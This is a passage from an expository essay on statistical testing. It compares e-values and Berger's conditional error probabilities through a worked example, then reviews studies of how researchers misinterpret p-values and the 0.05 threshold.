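With more options to choose from, the average loss can grow without limit.

With an e-value E, the officials can take any step that would lose no more than E if the vaccine is useless. In that case E averages at most 1, so their average loss is also at most 1. This guarantee holds even if someone thinks of the options only after seeing the data, and even if nobody knows what the options would have been with other data. Grünwald also proves that any rule with this guarantee must keep its losses within some e-value.

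The guarantee limits the average loss over all experiments in which the null hypothesis is true, including those where the officials did nothing. An analyst who gets an e-value of 100 may reject at the 1% level even if he had planned on 5%, but he cannot claim that at most 1% of such rejections are mistaken. Grünwald warns that this claim would require trustworthy priors.

Hopewell would lose power in exchange for this flexibility. If f is 10, he has a 31% chance of a likelihood ratio of 20 or more, compared with a 64% chance of rejecting with the one-sided test at the same level. He would need twice as many subjects to make up the difference. The gap arises because Markov's inequality gives only an upper bound on the rate of false rejection. His actual rate would be 0.6%, though he is willing to tolerate 5%.

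Confidence intervals also get wider. For data like his, Grünwald's 95% interval extends 2.72 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Hopewell's interval would run from −5.1 to 22.1 points. E-values designed for continuous monitoring let researchers recover much of the lost power by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but researchers have to plan studies differently to do this. Grünwald also admits that nobody has worked out good e-values for many common analyses, including several kinds of regression. E-values are more developed for clinical trials, where researchers have used them to combine studies that were still running.

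The ordinary test seems the better choice for a laboratory that runs one planned experiment and doesn't plan to extend it. The extra subjects are easier to justify when other people will add to the data or use the result for purposes the experimenter can't foresee, as Jeffrey thought they always would.

### Rejection with an error probability of 0.20

Another way to combine the schools is to keep the decision to accept or reject but attach an error probability that depends on the data. *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (Berger, 2003) begins by showing how much the three men's reports would differ. For a result 2.3 standard errors from the null value, Fisher would report a p-value of 0.021, Jeffreys a posterior probability of 0.28, and Neyman the error probability of 0.05 that he had chosen beforehand. For a result 2.9 standard errors away, Fisher would report 0.0037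 and Jeffreys 0.11, but Neyman would still report 0.05.

Neyman's error rate can be the same for strong and weak results because it averages over both. Berger's remedy is conditioning, which he introduces with a case we can picture as a faulty scale. Each reading is one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal probability. Someone weighs an object twice. If the readings differ, the true weight is halfway between them. If they agree, he guesses that both were too high. He will be right 75% of the time in the long run, but it would be silly to report 75% after seeing the readings, because he is certainly right if they differ and has a 50% chance of being right if they agree.

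To do the same for a test, Berger needs to decide which results count as equally strong. He uses p-values for this, as Fisher might have. Hopewell calculates one for each theory:

- If f is 0, the chance of a difference of 8.5 or more is 0.045.
- If f is 10, the chance of a difference of 8.5 or less is 0.38.

Hopewell rejects f = 0, the hypothesis with the smaller p-value, and uses the larger p-value, 0.38, to grade the strength of the evidence. The only other result with the same grade is a difference of 1.5 points, because it is as far from 0 as the observed 8.5 is from 10. That result would have led him to accept f = 0. If f is 0, 20% of the experiments that give one of these two results will give 8.5, and the test will wrongly reject f = 0. He therefore reports that he rejects f = 0 with a conditional error probability of 0.20.

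Someone who began with even odds also ended with a probability of 0.20 for f = 0. The two numbers always agree because they are calculated the same way, here as 1/(1 + 4.06). So Jeffreys could accept the report as a posterior probability and Neyman as an error rate, while Fisher would see a measure that varies with the strength of the evidence. The report also doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Berger doesn't claim that the three men would actually have agreed.

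Berger also suggests that Fisher might have objected to needing an alternative hypothesis, and that Neyman might have been uneasy about no longer choosing the cut-off. In Hopewell's experiment the cut-off is 5 points, and for a difference just above that, Hopewell would have to reject f = 0 with an error probability of nearly 0.5. Berger thinks that such a high error probability conveys the uncertainty well enough. Those who find it odd to reject on such weak evidence can leave a middle region in which the test gives no decision, as Birnbaum did. With the ordinary one-sided 5% cut-off, Hopewell would reject from 8.22 points upwards, but a result at that cut-off would carry an error probability of 0.22. To report an error probability of 0.05, he would need a difference of about 12.4 points.

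The agreement is partly by design, since Berger recommends his way of matching strong results with strong results largely because it gives the Bayesian answer. A frequentist could match them in other ways and get other numbers. One that Berger mentions uses the smaller p-value instead of the larger, and in his example its error probability never falls below a third, however strong the evidence against the null hypothesis becomes. The 0.20 is a frequency among experiments in which f is 0. It equals the share of such rejections that are wrong only if f = 0 and f = 10 are equally common.

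A composite alternative again requires a prior. Berger, Boukai and Wang (1997) extended the method to this case in *Unified Frequentist and Bayesian Testing of a Precise Hypothesis*, replacing the likelihood ratio with the Bayes factor. If Hopewell's alternative were the normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, he would still reject f = 0, but with an error probability of 0.41.

Berger had argued since 1985 that p-values have no long-run frequency interpretation. *P-values as Frequentist Measures* (2012), a post on Mayo's blog, objects that this contradicts Fisher, Neyman, Pearson, Cox and Lehmann. The post has a point, because if the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.03 or less occurs in 3% of experiments. But Berger is right that a p-value is a poor report of error. Suppose a researcher rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is below 0.05 and reports p as the error rate. If the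 null hypothesis is true, the error rates reported with these rejections will average 0.025, half the 0.05 rate at which the researcher rejects it.

### A verdict and a grade in one report

Suppose Hopewell reports a difference of 8.5 points with a standard error of 5, and says these data are 4.06 times as probable if f = 10 as if f = 0. He also reports that he does not reject f = 0, because he had decided to require a ratio of 20. These statements are consistent because, in Royall's terms, the ratio describes the evidence in the data, while the verdict is Hopewell's decision under a rule he adopted. The next student can multiply his ratio by the one from her own data and ignore his verdict.

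If he had used Berger's test, he would have written that he rejects f = 0 with an error probability of 0.20. That verdict is the opposite of his, but a reader can work out the same ratio of 4.06 from that report. The two reports differ only in how much evidence a rejection requires. Either verdict is harmless when reported with the ratio and the rule, but readers will be misled if a later paper repeats only "rejected" or "not rejected".

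The verdict adds more to the first report than to the second. A threshold of 20, fixed in advance, limits how often Hopewell will reject a true hypothesis, and colleagues can't learn this limit from the ratio alone. Under Berger's test he must reject one of the two theories whatever the data, so "reject" means only that the evidence favours f = 10, which is already clear from the number. A reader in a hurry may remember the verdict without the 0.20.

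## How researchers read the verdicts

Hopewell can put a verdict, a p-value and an interval in the same report, but this helps only if readers understand what each one means. Since the 1960s, psychologists and statisticians have tested this understanding, usually by showing researchers the results of an imaginary study and asking them to interpret the results. Even people who teach statistics often interpret them incorrectly.

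### How two theories became one

Most students now learn a test usually called null hypothesis significance testing (NHST). Fisher and Neyman would each recognise parts of it, but neither would accept the whole. Ting (2026), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, reduces it to two steps: stating a null hypothesis of no effect, then rejecting it if p is 0.05 or less and accepting it otherwise.

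The p-value and the word "significant" come from Fisher, and the choice between rejecting and accepting comes from Neyman and Pearson. Textbook authors merged the two theories, in what the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-authors called a "forced marriage", and dropped much of what had made each one cautious. Fisher treated a p-value above the threshold as inconclusive, but in the merged procedure it becomes a finding of no effect. Neyman and Pearson wanted a specific alternative, such as f = 10, and a balance between the two errors that suited the problem. In the merged procedure the alternative is only that there is some effect, so nobody can calculate beta, and alpha is 0.05 however serious a mistake would be.

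Researchers who learn the mixture of the two theories may read a p-value as both a measure of evidence and an error rate. Suppose Hopewell had found a difference of 10.5 points, with a p-value of 0.036. Fisher would have taken 0.036 as a measure of the evidence against f = 0. Neyman would have noted only that it was below 0.05, and the error rate of his rule would still have been 5%. Someone who combines the two readings may conclude that the rejection has a 3.6% chance of being wrong. Neither theory supports that conclusion. If f could only be 0 or 10, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the rejection was wrong would be 10%.

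Raymond Hubbard and M. J. Bayarri devoted a 2003 article to the confusion between p-values and Type I error rates, but it persists even in respected publications. The *New England Journal of Medicine* changed its reporting standards in response to the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement. According to *Dempster-Shafer P-values* (2024), the new standard took p = 0.05 to mean a 5% risk of a false positive, a reading that the statement had explicitly called incorrect. Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, warns students not to read a p-value as a Type I error rate. He then illustrates the warning with Berger's figures for results near p = 0.05, but he calls them values of alpha when they are the share of such results for which the null hypothesis is true.

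Perezgonzalez traces the merged procedure to E. F. Lindquist in 1940. Ting thinks it is almost impossible to say where it began, but has an explanation for why it spread. Only three American universities had statistics departments before the Second World War. Afterward, the GI Bill alone brought more than two million veterans to college, and government research funding grew quickly. Departments of psychology, education and economics ran their own statistics courses, often taught by a junior lecturer who knew little of the subject. In 1948 the statistician Harold Hotelling complained that textbook writers were copying from each other and accumulating errors. Ting argues that the merged procedure suited these conditions because non-experts could teach it, and editors and funders could use its verdicts to sort results without judging each study in detail.

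This is a plausible account of the spread, though Ting doesn't compare fields that grew quickly with fields that grew slowly, which would be a better test. It can't explain how the mixture started, since a review of older textbooks suggests that some authors were already mixing the terms before the war.

### Taking p for the probability of the hypothesis

In 1986 Michael Oakes published a survey of British academic psychologists that was one of the first to examine how researchers misunderstand p-values. Haller and Krauss ran a similar test in Germany in 2002. They showed psychologists and psychology students the result of a comparison of two averages (t = 2.7 with 18 degrees of freedom, p = 0.01) and asked them to mark six statements as true or false. One was that the result gives the probability that the null hypothesis is true. All six were false, and Haller and Krauss had warned in the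 instructions that this was possible.

| Group | Marked all six as false | Average number wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 44 students | 0 | 2.5 |
| 39 professors and lecturers who did not teach statistics | 4 | 2.0 |
| 30 professors and lecturers who taught statistics | 6 | 1.9 |

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, the proposal that Lakens and Gelman argued over, repeat these figures as an argument against significance testing. The second column looks worse than the third. With six chances to slip, a person who understands the subject fairly well could easily accept one false statement, and the teachers of statistics correctly rejected about two thirds of them. But someone tossing a coin would accept three on average, so the students did only slightly better than chance, and the teachers accepted almost as many false statements as their colleagues.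 (Rex Kline, a psychologist, later wrote that 80% to 90% of psychology professors hold "multiple false beliefs" about significance. Those percentages count everyone who accepted even one.)

The mistake is large. Starting from even odds, the bound that Sellke and colleagues derived for p = 0.01 is 11%, not 1%. Haller and Krauss did not test whether people who make this mistake use results differently. A psychologist could give the wrong definition and still wait for a replication before believing a result.

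Ting lists later surveys that found comparable misunderstandings in Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and Chile.

### The drop at 0.05

In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito reported that 19 psychologists' confidence in a finding fell sharply once its p-value rose above 0.05. They called this the cliff effect, a name still in use. Nelson and colleagues later found the same effect in 85 psychologists. Poitevineau and Lecoutre, however, found that only a small fraction of their participants treated 0.05 as an all-or-nothing threshold. These findings are compatible, because a very large drop in a few people's confidence can produce a sharp drop in the average.

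Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, noted that most of this work had tested only psychologists, and that some of it did not report the exact question. They recruited 113 researchers from a range of fields and told them about an imaginary drug trial with 50 or 200 Swedish adults. Participants moved a slider between "zero confidence" and "full confidence" to show how sure they were that the drug increased body weight. They did this for eight p-values between 0.001 and 0.8, and saw each result in four forms:

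- text giving the average, the 95% interval and the p-value
- the usual drawing of an interval, a line with a bar at each end
- a gradient plot, in which the colour fades gradually beyond the 95% limits
- a violin plot, which fades in the same way and also narrows towards its ends

Only the text gave the p-value. A second experiment replaced the text with a violin plot that had visible steps. In this experiment, 37 researchers compared a treated group with a placebo group, each drawn with its own interval.

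| Form | Average drop in confidence from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Text with p-value | 0.19 | – |
| Usual interval | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gradient plot | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Violin plot | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Violin plot with steps | – | 0.06 |

Confidence was on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants gave larger drops in confidence, of 0.29 for the usual interval and 0.15 for the gradient and violin plots.

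Some drop is reasonable, since p = 0.06 is slightly weaker evidence than p = 0.04. If all effects had been equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the drug increases weight would fall from 0.98 to 0.97. In Hopewell's experiment, a reader who began with even odds between f = 0 and f = 10 would lower the probability of f = 10 from 0.89 to 0.85. So even with the shaded plots, confidence dropped much more than the data justify, at least if people meant their confidence as a probability. They may not have, because the slider asked about their confidence in *claiming* an effect. Someone who follows a 5% rule for claims could set the slider near one end for p = 0.04 and near the other for p = 0.06 without contradicting themselves.

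Participants also differed widely. With the text, the middle 95% ranged from a drop in confidence of 0.72 to a rise of 0.19. Confidence shouldn't rise as evidence weakens, so some answers must have been careless or confused. Helske and colleagues reached the same conclusions after removing most participants whose confidence rose with the p-value.

The result for the usual interval is a problem for reformers, many of whom recommend intervals as a way to prevent yes-or-no thinking. Intervals may not work because readers can see the verdict at a glance from whether one end of the line stops just short of zero or just crosses it.

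The drop may have been so small in the second experiment because nothing visible happens at p = 0.05. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the p-value for the difference falls to about 0.006. But the second experiment also had few participants, and they were less confident overall, at about 0.5 for p = 0.04 compared with 0.7 in the first experiment. Helske and colleagues leave open whether the difference between the experiments is real.

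They expect the drop to be larger among researchers in general, because they recruited partly through social media and an online group of people who already argue against yes-or-no readings of data.

### When 8.2 is not more than 7.5

In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) described a study to researchers, including some who had published in leading medical and economics journals and members of a psychology journal's editorial board. Patients in one group lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, and those in another for 7.5 months. The researchers were asked which group had lived longer on average, "speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". The p-value has no bearing on the answer, yet they answered differently depending on whether it was above or below 0.05. When the p-value was 0.27, they tended to miss the difference.

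Hopewell's colleagues would make this mistake if they concluded from a p of 0.089 that his two groups had learned equally well. The group with the manipulation did better by 8.5 points. The true difference, f, remains uncertain.

One objection is that this was a trick question. Researchers know that 8.2 is more than 7.5, so they may have assumed that the question was about significance. McShane and Gal replied that asking whether 0.27 is significant is just as trivial, and that merely seeing a p-value had led people to ignore the question they were asked. The reply convinces me that researchers habitually look for significance, but it is weaker evidence of what they believe, because someone who skims a survey and answers the usual question may not be confused about the data.

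Their second study is harder to dismiss in this way because its questions were about future patients. Researchers judged how likely one treatment was to work better than another, and their answers again depended on which side of 0.05 the p-value fell. In a passage quoted in *a weapon of math destruction* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog, McShane and Gal add that the effect was weaker, though still present, when researchers made a hypothetical choice. Researchers therefore used the data more sensibly when deciding what to do, which is what Neyman thought tests were for.

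Statisticians made the same error. In *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, McShane and Gal (2017) tested them with a comparison of two drugs. In one version, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, with a p-value of 0.025. They asked which drug a patient should prefer to maximize the chance of recovery, assuming no earlier studies.

The answer is drug A, even with a much higher p-value, because nothing in the question favours B. With a p-value of 0.27, and if all differences were equally plausible beforehand, A would still have about an 86% chance of being the better drug. Statisticians nevertheless tended to base their answers on whether the p-value was below 0.05.

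When Gelman posted the paper on his blog, a commenter objected that no sensible patient would choose a drug without knowing its price and side effects. After someone pointed out that the question was only about recovery, the commenter conceded this but said there was then no real decision to make. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, because a patient with a real choice might well want strong evidence before taking the more expensive or less familiar drug. Habitually asking for p < 0.05 would then do less harm than it does in the survey.

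### A journal without p-values

In February 2015 the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, David Trafimow and Michael Marks, banned significance tests. Authors had to remove p-values, test statistics and any statement about "significant" differences before publication. The editors banned confidence intervals too, and said they would judge Bayesian analyses case by case. They asked instead for good descriptions of the data, including the size of each effect, and encouraged larger samples. They expected the ban to free authors from a rigid way of thinking and to improve the papers they sent in. (A task force of the American Psychological Association had considered recommending a ban in 1999 and decided against it. The journal *Political Analysis* banned p-values in 2018.)

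In *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* (2019), Ronald Fricker and colleagues examined the 31 articles that the psychology journal published in 2016. Seven articles gave effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. Fricker and colleagues used these and the sample sizes to calculate p-values for 64 effects, and half were above 0.05.

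Some authors have claimed much more than their data support. One article reported that the effect of reading about a protest on people's beliefs about justice depended on how much they identified with the protesters. The estimate for this interaction was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, which gives a p-value of about 0.21, but the article's title presents the interaction as a fact. Another article spends a page interpreting differences between averages, including one with a p-value of about 0.4.

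Other examples are less persuasive. Fricker and colleagues criticise two claims with p-values of 0.065 and 0.064. On the verbal scale that Muff and colleagues proposed, both results are weak evidence for an effect. A p-value of 0.049 would be hardly any stronger. Fricker and colleagues call the 0.05 line arbitrary, but they use it to decide which claims are overstated, so their count partly reflects the same abrupt change in verdict at 0.05.

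Fricker and colleagues also had nothing to compare the 31 articles with. Psychologists overstated their findings before 2015 and in journals without a ban, so we can't tell whether the ban made this worse without a count from before it or from a similar journal. Fricker and colleagues believe it did. Lakens formed a similar impression from some of the articles published in 2015, and complained that authors had been free to claim effects that looked a lot like noise.

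The ban did not test graded evidence, because it removed the measures of uncertainty along with the verdicts. Under its rules, Hopewell would have reported a gain of 8.5 points without the interval, which ran from −1.3 to 18.3. Readers could have calculated an interval from the standard deviation and the number of subjects in each group, but for 59 of the 64 effects the authors had given only the total number of subjects. Lakens makes the same objection to Pogrow's proposal to judge a treatment by comparing the treated group's raw performance with an existing benchmark. Such a comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

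In the 2016 articles, most first descriptions of an effect match the verdict of a 5% test, which suggests to Fricker and colleagues that some authors still ran the tests and then deleted them. One article reported a "c-value", which was a p-value calculated by resampling the data.

Restoring p-values would not have prevented every overstatement. The research articles contained 47 studies, and only four sampled from a general population. The rest mostly used students or people paid to answer surveys online. A small p-value does not help justify a claim about people in general when the sample was not meant to represent them.

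### The words, the threshold and the training

Replacing the word "significant" would not be enough to stop these mistakes. Helske and colleagues showed their participants text that gave only numbers, and the question about the two drugs gave a p-value without calling it significant or saying that the null hypothesis had been rejected. In both cases readers supplied the verdict themselves, and some will presumably do so again if Hopewell writes "weak evidence" next to 0.089.

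Changing the words could still help. An experiment could test this by giving the same results to randomly chosen readers, some in the old wording and some in the new, and comparing the conclusions they draw. Muradchanian and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment, but varied the measure rather than the wording. Sudden drops in confidence were more common when researchers saw p-values than when they saw Bayes factors, but they occurred with both. Ting cites the experiment as a sign that researchers are beginning to use Bayes factors as they used p-values, to make decisions automatically. That may be too pessimistic, since Bayes factors did better. But Bayes factors also have conventional boundaries, and if journals began to insist on a factor of 10, I would expect researchers' confidence to drop suddenly just below it.

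The threshold is a better explanation for the drop in confidence. The drop was largest when a drawing made the 5% line easiest to see, and smallest when the reader had to compare two intervals and could not see the line. Every plot in the first experiment still marked the 95% limits in some way, so Helske and colleagues suggest testing plots without that boundary. But the threshold has little to do with the mistakes that Haller and Krauss recorded. Their p-value of 0.01 was well below 0.05, and a person who thinks a p-value is the probability of the null hypothesis would still think so if researchers abandoned thresholds.

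Statistical training may contribute to these mistakes. McShane and Gal found that undergraduates with no statistical training were less likely than researchers to deny a plain difference in the data. The undergraduates didn't necessarily understand evidence better. The p-value was probably just an unfamiliar number to them, and ignoring it is right when the question is about the sample but not when it is about f. Still, the researchers must have learned somewhere to look at the p-value first. In the first experiment by Helske and colleagues, the 21 participants from statistics and machine learning had the largest drops of any group. Many courses also teach the subject incorrectly. Cassidy and colleagues (2019) found that 89% of introductory psychology textbooks that define or explain statistical significance do so incorrectly.

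Ting doubts that better teaching alone would change practice, because the merged procedure is so useful to the institutions that rely on it. Better textbooks might correct the definition of a p-value, but students who learn that p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same evidence will still find that a result with 0.04 is much easier to publish.
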